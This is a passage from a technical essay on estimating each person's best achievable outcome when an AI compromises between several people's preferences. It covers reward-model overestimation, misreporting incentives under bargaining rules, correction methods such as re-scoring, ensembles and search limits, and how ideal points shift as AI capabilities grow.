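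People who answer few comparisons probably have more inflated ideal points. Statistical errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so if Ana answers a quarter as many comparisons as Ben, her errors are about twice as large. If τ/σ is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, their ideal points are too high by factors of 1.41 and 1.12. On the quarter circle, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives Ana 0.78 and Ben 0.62, while relative utilitarianism gives Ana 0.62 and Ben 0.78. Answering inconsistently has a similar effect to answering fewer comparisons, because each answer provides less information.

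The inflation may also be larger for people with unusual preferences. A model that shares most of its structure between people learns that structure mainly from people with common tastes. The policies that someone with rare tastes would like best are also less likely to resemble any that people have judged, and the model's errors may be especially large for such policies.

This is an inference from how the models work, and no study appears to have measured how much inflation differs between people. The effect also depends on how the developer fits the model. If the developer shrinks uncertain scores towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend, the highest score falls below the true ideal point, and it falls further for people with less data. In the example, the factors become 0.71 for Ana and 0.89 for Ben. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives Ana 0.62 and Ben 0.78, so shrinking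 the scores reverses who gains. A model that can't represent a person's rare taste might also miss the policies the person would value most, and so underestimate their ideal point.

### Incentives to misstate one's best outcome

If the developer's mistakes can help Ana, she may want to cause them. The quarter circle suggests that she should appear to have a higher ideal point under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and a lower one under relative utilitarianism. She can't do this by scaling up all her reported utilities, because normalization removes the scale, so she can only misstate how her best outcome compares with the others. Aziz lists the removal of scale as one of the reasons to normalize, since otherwise an agent who reports the highest utilities for every item would get all of them.

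In the land example, she actually values mixed planting the same as a 90% chance of the wood. If she claims only 64%, her model looks just like the one in which the wood scores 14, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 7.2 instead of 6. But if she claims less than 60%, the AI tosses a coin to choose between the wood and the farm, and she gets 5. To exaggerate safely, she has to know roughly Ben's utilities.

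Under relative utilitarianism, she would instead claim to be easily satisfied. On the quarter circle, suppose she says that nothing above 0.8 makes her any happier. Her ideal point then appears to be 0.8, so the AI maximizes a/0.8 + b, and she gets 0.78 instead of 0.71. Her best claim is about 0.79, which gets her about 0.79, and any lower claim would get her less.

Appearing to have a low ideal point isn't always the best strategy under relative utilitarianism, because a person's favourite policy may have a chance of winning. The AI correctly chooses mixed planting, which is worth 20 to Ben. If he claims that mixed planting is worth less than a tenth of the farm, mixed planting's total falls below 1, and the farm and the wood tie for first place. A fair coin toss between them is worth 25 to him. He gains by making his best outcome look better compared with mixed planting. More generally,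 a person under this rule should understate the differences above the outcome they are aiming for and exaggerate those below it.

Economists have mostly studied misreporting in the division of goods. They let each person report a whole utility function, apply a bargaining rule to the reports, and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Concavity is central to this work. A person's utility function is concave if each additional amount of a good adds less utility than the one before. Such a person might value half of a good at 71% of the whole, and they are averse to risk.

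Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarizes the main results for when everyone knows how people rank the outcomes but not how strongly they feel. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a person benefits from declaring a less concave utility function. This resembles Ana's exaggeration because it makes the whole good look better compared with half of it. Under Nash's rule, declaring the least concave function allowed is the best strategy whatever the others report, and if there is only one good to divide, everyone gets an equal share. So Nash's rule can reward people for exaggerating their best outcome even though it doesn't use ideal points. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the underlying link between low risk aversion and success in bargaining is fragile under both rules.

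The equal shares also depend on requiring concave reports. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes two people who divide two goods and differ only in their aversion to risk. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives the more risk-averse person a third of everything. If reports must be concave, the less risk-averse person does best by staying honest. The more risk-averse person claims to be less averse to risk and gets half, so lying makes the division more equal. If non-concave reports are also allowed, that person's share in an efficient equilibrium can range from a quarter to a half, and whoever can commit to a report first has an advantage.

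If people can also lie about how they rank the outcomes, no strategy is best whatever the others report. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a class of two-person rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. It finds that, roughly, any division people could reach by trading in a competitive market with equal budgets is also the result of some equilibrium of misreporting. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) proves the same for relative utilitarianism with any number of people. The rules that respond in opposite directions to a developer's mistake can therefore lead to the same divisions when everyone misreports strategically. It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI's policies, which usually can't be split and traded like goods.

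Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, is more pessimistic. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can pick any single outcome that both sides prefer to no agreement, and force it by declaring all the alternatives worse than no agreement. This works under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, though under Kalai-Smorodinsky the liar must also make the chosen outcome look fair.

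For example, suppose Ana reports 10 for the wood, 4 for mixed planting and −6 for the farm. Mixed planting now appears to give both her and Ben 40% of their ideal points, and no lottery gives both of them more, so the AI chooses it with certainty. Ana really gets 9 instead of 6, and Ben gets 20 instead of 30. She still reports 10 for the wood and has changed only how it compares with everything else. A follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, claims that all bargaining rules that depend only on the disagreement point and the two utility functions are equally vulnerable. Armstrong expects that if both people lie like this, they will reach no agreement unless one outcome is better for both than all the others. He also stresses that the liar needs to know the other side's preferences. With an AI, Ana would also have to anticipate which policies the search will find.

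Binois and colleagues warn that players could use transformations such as logarithms to shift the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in their favor, or could distort it by accident. They propose applying the rule to ranks instead, so that each person's utility for an option is the share of options that are no better for that person. The ideal point is then always 100%, so nobody can inflate it, though people can still lie about the order. But the ranks depend on which options are in the comparison and how many similar ones there are.

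### Treutlein's case against summing normalized utilities

Treutlein objects to summing normalized utilities because, even if all the estimates are correct, the result can leave someone worse off than they would be without any compromise. In his example, two players each choose between actions A and B.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
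| A | B | −3 | −1 |
| B | A | −1 | 3 |
| B | B | −4 | 2 |

Each player does better with A whatever the other does, so without a compromise both choose A and get 0. Treutlein normalizes by the variance of each player's utilities, which is the same for both, so the normalized sum is highest in the third row. In that row, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 3. Rescaling each player's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives the same result, because both ranges are 4. Treutlein argues that a rational player 1 would refuse to take part, and he prefers rules that choose an outcome directly and guarantee that nobody loses.

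The example is less damaging than it looks, because no outcome makes both players better off than the default. They therefore have nothing to bargain over, and Treutlein's own formal model excludes such cases. A utilitarian could also reply that a fair compromise should sometimes require one player to give up 1 so that another gains 3. That reply is weaker if the compromise needs player 1's consent.

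A better reply is to keep the sum but restrict the options. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, considers only efficient outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as the status quo. Among these, the rule maximizes

the sum over i of (b_i − q_i) / (M_i − q_i),

where b_i is person i's utility, q_i is their utility under the status quo, and M_i is the most they could get from any of the remaining outcomes. In Treutlein's example, only the default remains, so player 1 loses nothing. The same restriction would limit the harm from an inflated M_i, since the error could reduce a person's gain but not push them below the status quo, provided that the scores for the candidate policies are accurate.

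Pivato also argues for the sum by considering a group that must choose one rule for a long series of future bargaining problems, in which each member is equally likely to be in any role. For a certain class of random problems, relative utilitarianism gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the scale of people's utilities. Someone who gets little in one problem can expect to make up for it in others. But this argument also assumes that errors in the ideal points are equally likely to affect any member. If Ana's unusual preferences inflate her ideal point more than Ben's in every problem, relative utilitarianism always gives her too little weight, and she can't expect later problems to compensate her.

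The deeper disagreement is about whether options that the AI doesn't choose should affect the compromise. Treutlein finds it appealing that removing such an option leaves Nash's solution unchanged. Dhillon and Mertens start from the opposite view, arguing that if comparisons between people are to have empirical meaning, the evidence that Ana prefers one policy more strongly than Ben prefers another has to come from how each of them compares those policies with other alternatives. On this view, a rule that compares people has to depend on more than the policy it chooses. Relative utilitarianism uses each person's best and worst options, so it relies on an estimate of the best one, which is where a search is most likely to find a policy that the model overrates.

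## Ways to correct or bound the estimate

### Asking the person again

The most direct correction is to have Ana judge the policy that the search found for her. If her judgement v is right on average, then

E[v] = E[u(π̂)] ≤ I,

because no feasible policy is worth more to her than her best one. The new score is therefore a lower bound on her ideal point on average, although a single noisy judgement can come out above it. Re-scoring removes the overvaluation but leaves the search shortfall.

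The shortfall can be large. In the five-policy example, Ana's ideal point is 70, and the full search found policy E, which the model scored at 90. Ana would value E at 20, so using her judgment instead of the model's score changes the estimate from 20 too high to 50 too low. The developer would do better to show her C, D and E, the policies that searches of different lengths found, because she would value C at 70. Showing her several policies also helps in the normal model with 1,000 policies and equally large errors and utilities. There, the top-scoring policy is worth 2.29 on average and the best one 3.24. If Ana judges the ten highest-scoring policies without error, the best of the ten averages about 3.0, which closes about three quarters of the gap.

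If her judgements are noisy, taking the highest of the ten brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. To avoid this, she can judge the ten policies twice. The developer then uses the first round to pick a policy and the second to estimate its value.

Her answers also have to be on the same scale as her other utilities. Suppose mixed planting is worth 9 to her and the lower anchor is worth 0. The developer can look for the probability p at which she is indifferent between mixed planting for certain and a gamble that gives her the new policy with probability p and the lower anchor otherwise. The new policy is then worth 9/p. If each question halves the remaining range, seven consistent answers determine p to within one percentage point. But even errors in p that average to zero make 9/p too high on average. If the correct p is 0.9 and she is equally likely to answer 0.8 or 1, the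 policy's estimated value averages 10.1 instead of 10.

### Asking a second model

To spare Ana these questions, the developer could train a second reward model on a separate set of her answers and use it to score π̂. If both models' errors were pure noise, the second model wouldn't tend to overrate the policy that the first one picked. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this isn't enough when the models share a bias. Separate data don't help if both models are too simple or if both use regularization, which prevents overfitting by pulling predictions towards a default where data are scarce.

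For example, the straight line fitted to Ana's answers about sparse woods predicted a utility of 32 at 1,000 trees per acre, where the true value is 0. A second line, fitted to other answers about sparse woods, would overestimate the utility there too.

Bastani and colleagues tested the problem on the assignment of refugees to cities. They built a simulation in which no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method, which evaluates policies with a predictive model, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22–75%. This doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on such a model. Bastani and colleagues also found that 53 of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions they collected from the journal *Management Science* evaluated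 policies with a predictive model.

Their preferred alternative is inverse probability weighting. It uses only recorded cases in which the old policy made the choice that the new one would make, and gives more weight to choices that were unlikely under the old policy. This works badly for a strongly optimized policy. Best-of-1,000 picks a response from the top 0.5% of the starting policy's responses more than 99% of the time, but 100 responses that Ana has judged include an average of only 0.5 from that range. So the developer still has to ask her about the optimized policy.

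### Choosing with some data and measuring with the rest

If Ana has judged each of several finalists many times, the developer can split her judgements instead of asking for new ones. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) compares two ways of estimating the highest true mean among several options. The maximum estimator takes the highest average among the options, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse and is never too low on average. Cross-validation picks an option with one part of the data, measures it with the rest, then swaps the parts and repeats. Van Hasselt proves that cross-validation is never too high on average. It is exactly right on average only if it never picks an inferior option, for example when all the options are equally good.

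No estimator of the best option's value is right on average in every case. If two options have true means μ₁ and μ₂, then max(μ₁, μ₂) has a kink where the means are equal. An estimator's average result changes smoothly as the true means change, so it can't match the maximum everywhere.

Either method can be less accurate than the other. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 100,000 visitors saw 1,000 advertisements with identical 50% click rates. The maximum estimator was more than 15 percentage points too high, while cross-validation was unbiased. In another, 300,000 visitors saw advertisements with click rates spread evenly from 2% to 5%. The maximum estimator was the most accurate method with 30 advertisements and the least accurate with 3,000. More advertisements meant fewer visitors for each one and smaller differences between neighbouring click rates, so noise more often determined which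 advertisement appeared best. Berman and colleagues likewise find that splitting the data works best when two treatments are equally good, and they warn that correcting for bias usually makes an estimate more variable.

Van Hasselt recommends computing both estimates. If they are close, both are more likely to be accurate. The true value often lies between them, but he advises against averaging them because one can be badly biased while the other is nearly right.

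He also warns that Bayesian estimates of the maximum, such as the posterior expectation discussed earlier, can be too high. Take two coins that each land heads half the time, and toss each of them twice. If we start by believing that every probability of heads is equally likely, the Bayesian estimate of the higher probability averages 0.658, slightly further from the true value of 0.5 than the maximum estimator's 0.656. This happens because a uniform belief about each coin implies that the better of the two probably has a high probability of heads. With 1,000 policies and independent uniform beliefs between 0 and 1, the expected maximum would be 0.999 before Ana had answered any questions.

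### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods lower a policy's score where the reward model is uncertain, and they ask nothing more of the person. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r₅ for a response:

- the average of the scores,
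- the lowest score,
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiments used a larger reward model as the source of true reward, with 25% of the training labels changed at random. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 candidates, true reward declined when scores were averaged, but not with the lowest-score or variance rules. Final true reward was up to about 75% higher than with single models. With reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

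*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce such failures but don't eliminate them, because all the models in an ensemble can make similar errors. Ensembles did better when their models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

How much the models' errors have in common also determines whether the estimated ideal point is too high or too low. This example uses the normal model again, with 1,000 policies, a true ideal point 3.2 above the average policy, and five reward models that each have errors as large as the true differences between policies. The last two columns show the average highest score.

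| Share of error variance common to all five models | Using the average score | Using the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Half | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| All | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The lowest-score rule gives too low an estimate if the models' errors are independent, and is no better than using a single model if their errors are identical. The developer can't tell from the models' disagreement how large their common error is. For example, five straight lines fitted to Ana's answers about her wood would all predict about 32 for 1,000 trees per acre. The table uses the average policy's true utility as the lower anchor. If the lowest-score rule sets that anchor too, both ends of the scale are lower, and the distance between them in the first row is 3.8 instead of 2.7.

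The variance penalty also causes a problem when comparing people. Doubling all of Ana's scores doubles their average but quadruples their variance, so the same λ penalizes her uncertain policies more heavily. The developer has to standardize the scores before applying the penalty.

More recent work derives such penalties from general principles. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a probability distribution over possible scores. One of its two derivations considers the worst distribution close to the model's own, as measured by KL divergence. If the model's distribution is normal, a standard calculation reduces this to the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as in the third rule. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also lowers rewards where human judges disagree. The evidence comes from simple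 simulations with artificial judges. The method also assumes that large errors occur only where measured uncertainty is high, which isn't true of Ana's wood. Disagreement between people is also the wrong measure for one person's ideal point, since Ben's dislike of a policy doesn't make Ana's liking for it uncertain.

All these methods aim to choose a good policy rather than estimate the value of the best one. Uncertainty about a policy lowers its pessimistic score but raises the expected value of the best policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a choice between two actions where one has a slightly higher estimated reward but is much more uncertain. Suppose, similarly, that one policy is worth exactly 5.0 to Ana and another has an expected utility of 5.1, with a standard deviation of 3. A cautious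 AI would follow the first policy, and a pessimistic estimate of her ideal point would be 5.0. But the expected value of the better of the two policies is about 6.2, because the uncertain one may be worth much more than 5.

### Limiting the search

The most complete theory of pessimism for best-of-n comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε², its average squared error on responses from the starting policy π₀. They measure how far another policy π moves from π₀ by

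C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where the average is over the responses that π gives. These two numbers limit the overvaluation. Averaging the model's error r − u over π's responses is the same as averaging (π/π₀)(r − u) over π₀'s responses, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[r − u] ≤ ε√C(π).

A policy's score minus ε√C(π) is therefore a lower bound on its true utility, and hence on Ana's ideal point. By the same argument, the true utility of any policy with C(π) ≤ c is at most the highest score among such policies plus ε√c.

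The guarantee is weak for strong searches. For best-of-n without ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the limit on overvaluation is 2.9ε for 16 candidates and 22ε for 1,000. In the normal model with errors half as large as the true differences, the limit for 1,000 policies would be 11.2, while the actual overvaluation averages 0.7. The limit is loose because it also covers cases where the errors are concentrated on the responses the search favours. Huang and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no method can do much better. For any C of at least 16, there are cases in which every method falls short of some policy with that C by at least a quarter of ε√C.

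They also show that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and they propose an alternative that penalizes C instead of KL divergence. The difference matters for rare, extreme responses. The policy described earlier that gives a one-in-a-trillion response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.22, but its C is about 100 million. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but didn't fall under their method. Their method's score also stops rising after a certain number of candidates. An ideal point estimated this way therefore no longer depends on computing power, but it does depend on the strength of the penalty, which the developer has to choose.

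A simpler precaution is to match the KL budget to the amount of data, for example by stopping at log(1 + 2M) for M comparisons, where the limit on useful search described earlier levels off. This rule is an untested extrapolation from theory, and it treats people unequally. If Ana has answered 22 questions and Ben 300, their budgets are 3.8 and 6.4. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, Ben's estimate can be 30% higher than Ana's only because he answered more questions. It seems better to give both the smaller budget. Both estimates may then be too low, but the error largely cancels in the compromise if it is similar for both.

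### Estimating the best value without finding the best policy

In some cases a developer can estimate Ana's ideal point from fewer answers than it would take to find the policy that achieves it. Kong, Valiant and Brunskill (2019), in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits*, consider an AI that meets a series of unrelated situations and chooses one of K actions in each. A list x of d numbers describes the situation, and the reward from action a is

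β_a · x + b_a + noise,

where the d weights in β_a and the constant b_a are unknown. The best policy takes the best action in every situation, so its value is the average of max_a(β_a · x + b_a) over situations.

If the numbers in x are independent and standard normal, the expected rewards of the K actions are jointly normal, with means b_a and covariances β_a · β_a'. The value of the best policy depends only on these means and covariances, so the developer doesn't need the individual weights.

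For example, suppose the AI can plant oaks or pines on each plot, and Ana's utility for each is normally distributed across plots with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two utilities are independent, the best policy is worth 0.56 per plot on average. If they always rise and fall together, it is worth 0, and if they always move in opposite directions, it is worth 0.80. The developer can estimate the best policy's average value without knowing which soils suit oaks.

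Covariances are easier to estimate than weights. For a single action, if y is the reward Ana reports, the average of yx is β. For two separate reports i and j, the product y_i y_j (x_i · x_j) therefore averages β · β. Each product is very noisy, with a variance roughly proportional to d, but N reports provide about N²/2 pairs. The variance of the average over all pairs is roughly proportional to d/N² when N is smaller than d, so N only needs to grow in proportion to √d. Estimating the weights takes about d reports. With 10,000 features, this means about 100 reports per action instead of 10,000, apart from factors that depend on K and the precision required. The developer then simulates the joint normal distribution with the estimated covariances and averages the highest reward across draws. The result can be too high or too low, but it doesn't have the upward bias that comes from searching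 for a high score.

Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, extend the idea to situations that aren't normally distributed. In their model, one set of d weights θ applies to known features φ(x, a) of each situation and action. Their practical method estimates an upper bound, again from about √d reports:

1. Split the reports in two and make a rough estimate of θ from each half.
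2. For every pair of actions, combine the two estimates to find the average squared difference between the actions' rewards. The halves have independent errors, so this is correct on average even if both estimates of θ are poor.
3. Find a joint normal distribution that matches these differences as closely as possible.
4. Simulate it and average the highest reward.

If the features are normally distributed, the result estimates the best policy's value. Otherwise it is an upper bound only up to an unspecified constant factor, and it can be too high by a factor that grows like √log K. Suppose each of 1,000 actions is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to Ana, independently in each situation. In almost every situation, at least one action is worth 1, so her ideal point is 1, but the method gives 3.24, the average maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws.

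Lee and colleagues also prove that the reduction in reports depends on the structure they assume. If K actions have unrelated rewards, estimating the best value takes about as many reports as finding the best action. A linear reward alone isn't enough, since the features also have to vary in enough independent directions.

These assumptions are doubtful for language models. A reward model with personal weights on shared functions is linear in form, but that form usually holds only for outputs similar to its training data. Ana's utility for trees per acre looked linear up to 200 but was not linear beyond that. The methods also need a list of actions, and they learn from actions chosen uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 words, nearly all of them gibberish, and √log K is about 30. The methods assume that an AI's choices don't affect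 which situations come up later, but they can. Ana would also have to give numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and rate many poor results.

### From two bounds to an interval

A lower and an upper bound together give an interval for the ideal point. Suppose Ana's fresh judgement v of the policy found has a normal error with standard deviation s. With 95% probability, the policy is worth at least v − 1.64s, and her ideal point can't be lower than that. For the upper end, suppose the reward model's error on the truly best policy is normal with standard deviation τ. With 95% probability, the model underrates that policy by at most 1.64τ. The highest score is at least as high as that policy's score, so

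v − 1.64s ≤ I ≤ max_i r_i + 1.64τ

holds with a probability of at least 90%. This is true for any number of policies and any correlation between their errors. In the normal model with τ = 1 and s = 0.3, the average interval runs from 1.8 to 6.2, around a true ideal point of 3.24. The upper end is the less reliable one, since the best policy may be unfamiliar and the model may underrate it by much more than τ suggests.

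The interval can be narrower for a few finalists that Ana has judged repeatedly. Berman and colleagues point out that standard resampling methods fail when the best options are nearly tied, and offer a procedure that reached the intended coverage in all their simulations.

A wide interval is harmless if every value in it leads to the same compromise. In the land example, the AI may have better policies for Ana and Ben that nobody has identified, so suppose Ana's ideal point is between 10 and 14 and Ben's is between 50 and 60. The candidates are still the wood, mixed planting and the farm, with their correct utilities and lower anchors of 0.

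| Ana's ideal point | Ben's ideal point | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | Ana 5.4, Ben 32.1 | Mixed planting |
| 10 | 50 | Ana 6.0, Ben 30.0 | Mixed planting |
| 14 | 60 | Ana 6.6, Ben 28.1 | Mixed planting |
| 14 | 50 | Ana 7.2, Ben 25.9 | Mixed planting |

Relative utilitarianism picks mixed planting whenever Ana's ideal point is between 5% and 30% of Ben's. This is true in all four cases, so the developer doesn't need better estimates to use this rule. As long as Ben's ideal point is at least 50, the developer only still needs to know whether Ana's is below 15, which is easier to answer than how high it is. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes whenever the ratio of their ideal points does, so the developer has to decide whether a range of 5.4 to 7.2 for Ana is acceptable. If it isn't, asking Ana more questions would help most, because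 her interval is wider in relative terms.

With 1,000 people, there are too many combinations of high and low values to try them all, but relative utilitarianism doesn't require it. To check whether policy A always beats policy B, the developer assigns everyone who prefers A their highest possible ideal point, which minimizes their weight, and everyone who prefers B their lowest. If A still has the higher total, it beats B for every combination of values in the intervals. The developer runs this check once for each rival policy.

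### Doing without the maximum

A compromise could also replace the ideal point with something easier to estimate, such as the utility that only 1% of policies exceed. The developer would score randomly drawn policies and take the 99th percentile, without any optimization. This estimate stabilizes as the sample grows, and a few badly overrated policies hardly affect it. In the earlier example, adding ten unfamiliar policies with large errors to 1,000 familiar ones raised the highest score from 3.6 to about 15.5, but raised the 99th percentile only from 2.6 to 2.8.

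The percentile is still too high, because errors spread out all the scores. If errors are as large as the true differences, the 99th percentile of the scores is 41% above that of the true utilities, which is the same relative error as for the maximum. The percentile also depends on how the developer draws the policies, and it works badly for rare tastes. If only one policy in 1,000 is worth anything to Ana, her 99th percentile is 0, and the developer can't divide by it.

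*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses only the order in which each person ranks the policies. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-dimensional solid, and each point in it corresponds to a policy. A person's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies they like no better than that one. This score runs from 0 to 1, whatever the units of the person's utilities.

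One of their rules maximizes the sum of these scores, and another, called max-quantile, maximizes the lowest score. They prove that some policy gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, no matter how many people there are or what they want. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity achieves this, and max-quantile usually does better.

In the land example, the solid is a triangle of all the lotteries over the three policies. The max-quantile rule mixes 82% mixed planting with 18% farm, which gives Ana 7.3 and Ben 25.5. Each of them likes this at least as much as 60% of all the lotteries. If Ana's model scores the wood at 14 instead of 10, she gets 8.1, so an overrated policy can still change the result. But a single policy would normally take up much less of the volume than it does in this small example.

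The result now depends on how the developer describes the options. If the AI can plant the wood with a green or a brown fence, and neither owner cares which, the solid gains a dimension and more of its volume lies near the wood. The max-quantile rule then gives Ana 8.5 and Ben 21.5. Duplicate options like these don't change the ideal points. When several policies tie, Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest total utility, which seems to bring back the problem of scale. Normalizing the utilities first would solve this, but their normalization uses each person's maximum.

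Their experiments simulated the inspection of five warehouses, with up to ten people who cared about different ones. To estimate the volumes, they drew 500,000 random policies and fitted a smooth curve to each person's utilities. Max-quantile gave the most equal results of the six rules they compared. It easily beat the rule that maximizes total utility, but they had deliberately put the utilities on different scales and added them up without rescaling them, so the comparison shows little about relative utilitarianism.

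For a language model, policies drawn uniformly from the whole solid would produce random text. Almost any sensible policy would beat nearly all of them for everyone, so sensible policies would all get nearly the same score. The developer could draw responses from the existing AI instead, but each person's score would then depend on how well that AI already serves them. Suppose 99% of its responses are worth nothing to Carla and 1% are worth 10. A response worth only 0.1 to her would score 99%.

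## How ideal points move when the AI can do more

A correct estimate of Ana's ideal point can go out of date, because the ideal point depends on what the AI can do. If a new version of the AI can carry out a policy that she values more than any available before, her ideal point rises. Such a change in the true ideal point, caused by a change in the feasible policy set, is called anchor drift. Inflation is an error in the estimate, so a perfect model of Ana would remove it but would not prevent drift. A longer search through the same policies can raise the estimate, but not the ideal point.

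The estimate equals the true ideal point plus inflation, so between any two dates

change in estimate = drift + change in inflation.

New abilities can raise an ideal point or leave it unchanged, but they can't lower it. Suppose the new set Π′ contains every policy in the old set Π, and let π* be Ana's best policy in Π. Since π* is also in Π′,

I(Π′) ≥ E[u | π*] = I(Π).

The two ideal points are equal if no new policy is worth more to her than π*. The proof assumes that the AI keeps its old abilities and that the old policies are worth as much to her as before. Her ideal point can fall if the developer blocks some policies as unsafe, or if a disease makes woods less pleasant.

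By the same argument, the worst feasible policy can only get worse or stay equally bad. If relative utilitarianism uses that policy as the lower anchor, new abilities can widen a person's utility range at both ends. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes each person's weight under this rule as the inverse of that range, so new abilities can reduce a person's weight but never increase it. Relative weights stay the same if everyone's range grows by the same factor, and otherwise shift toward people whose ranges grow by a smaller factor.

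### Why some ideal points rise more than others

Suppose the AI can bring R acres of wasteland into use and divide them between Ana and Ben. Ana wants a wood to walk in, and each additional acre adds less value for her than the one before. She values x acres at 10x/(x + 1), which never reaches 10. Ben wants farmland and values every acre at 5, so he is indifferent between 50 acres for certain and an even chance of 100 acres or none. Ana would much prefer the certain 50. Each person's ideal point is the value to that person of having all R acres, and both lower anchors are 0.

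| Acres | Ana's ideal point | Ben's ideal point | Acres Ana gets | Acres Ben gets | Share of ideal point each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 8 | 8.9 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 24 | 9.6 | 120 | 4 | 20 | 83% |
| 99 | 9.9 | 495 | 9 | 90 | 91% |

From the first row to the last, Ana's ideal point rises by 32%, while Ben's becomes 33 times as high. The last three columns show the compromise. Relative utilitarianism, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Nash's rule all choose the same division here, because the situation is symmetric once both utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Under relative utilitarianism, at 3 acres one unit of Ben's utility counts half as much as one of Ana's, and at 99 acres it counts a fiftieth as much. Ben still gets most of the new land, because Ana soon has little use for more, and both gain at every step.

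If Ben's wants and the land are both unlimited, he has no ideal point. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) mentions economic models of this kind, in which people always want to consume more and consumption has no upper bound.

Ideal points can also jump. Someone who cares only about curing a disease is indifferent among all the AI's policies until the AI can find a cure. Relative utilitarianism leaves this person out of the sum until then, and afterwards scales their utility from 0 to 1 like everyone else's.

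### When a better option leaves someone worse off

Giving the AI new abilities doesn't always help both people. Suppose the AI can choose option A, choose option B, or do nothing, which is worth 0 to both. Later it can also choose C.

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C (later) | 0 | 90 |

Ben's ideal point is 9 at first and 90 once C is feasible. Ana's is 10 throughout. The relative utilitarian totals are:

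| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C | 10/10 + 4/9 = 1.44 | 5/10 + 9/9 = 1.50 | not feasible |
| After C | 10/10 + 4/90 = 1.04 | 5/10 + 9/90 = 0.60 | 0/10 + 90/90 = 1.00 |

The AI switches from B to A because something better for Ben became possible, and he falls from 9 to 4. Neither person has changed their mind about A or B. Ben loses 5 when the AI chooses A over B in both cases, but that was 56% of his range before and is only 6% now. The AI doesn't choose C, which would have made up for his loss, because its total is slightly lower than A's.

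Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with lotteries, Ana loses instead. Before C is available, the AI chooses A with probability 47% and B with probability 53%. This gives Ana 7.37 and Ben 6.63, or 74% of each person's ideal point. After C becomes available, the AI chooses A with probability 51% and C with probability 49%. This gives Ana 5.11 and Ben 46.0, or 51% of each person's new ideal point.

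If the developer added C but left Ben's ideal point at 9, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give Ana 9.47 and Ben 8.53, which is more than either had before. Ana's loss therefore comes from the rise in Ben's ideal point, not from C being available. Under relative utilitarianism, the same outdated ideal point would give C a total of 10, so the AI would choose C and Ana would get nothing.

### What monotonicity protects

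Ben's gain under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reflects individual monotonicity, the principle described earlier, which the solution satisfies. The principle applies here because Ana's ideal point is still 10 and Ben can have at least as much as before at every level of Ana's utility.

To prove this for two people, let β be the fraction of their ideal points that both get before the change, and β′ the fraction afterwards. If Ben ended up with less utility than before, β′ would have to be smaller than β, because his ideal point has not fallen. Ana would then also end up with less, because her ideal point is the same. But the old compromise is still feasible and would be better for both, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two people never selects an outcome when another feasible one is better for both. Relative utilitarianism does not rule out such a loss, as Ben's fall from 9 to 4 shows.

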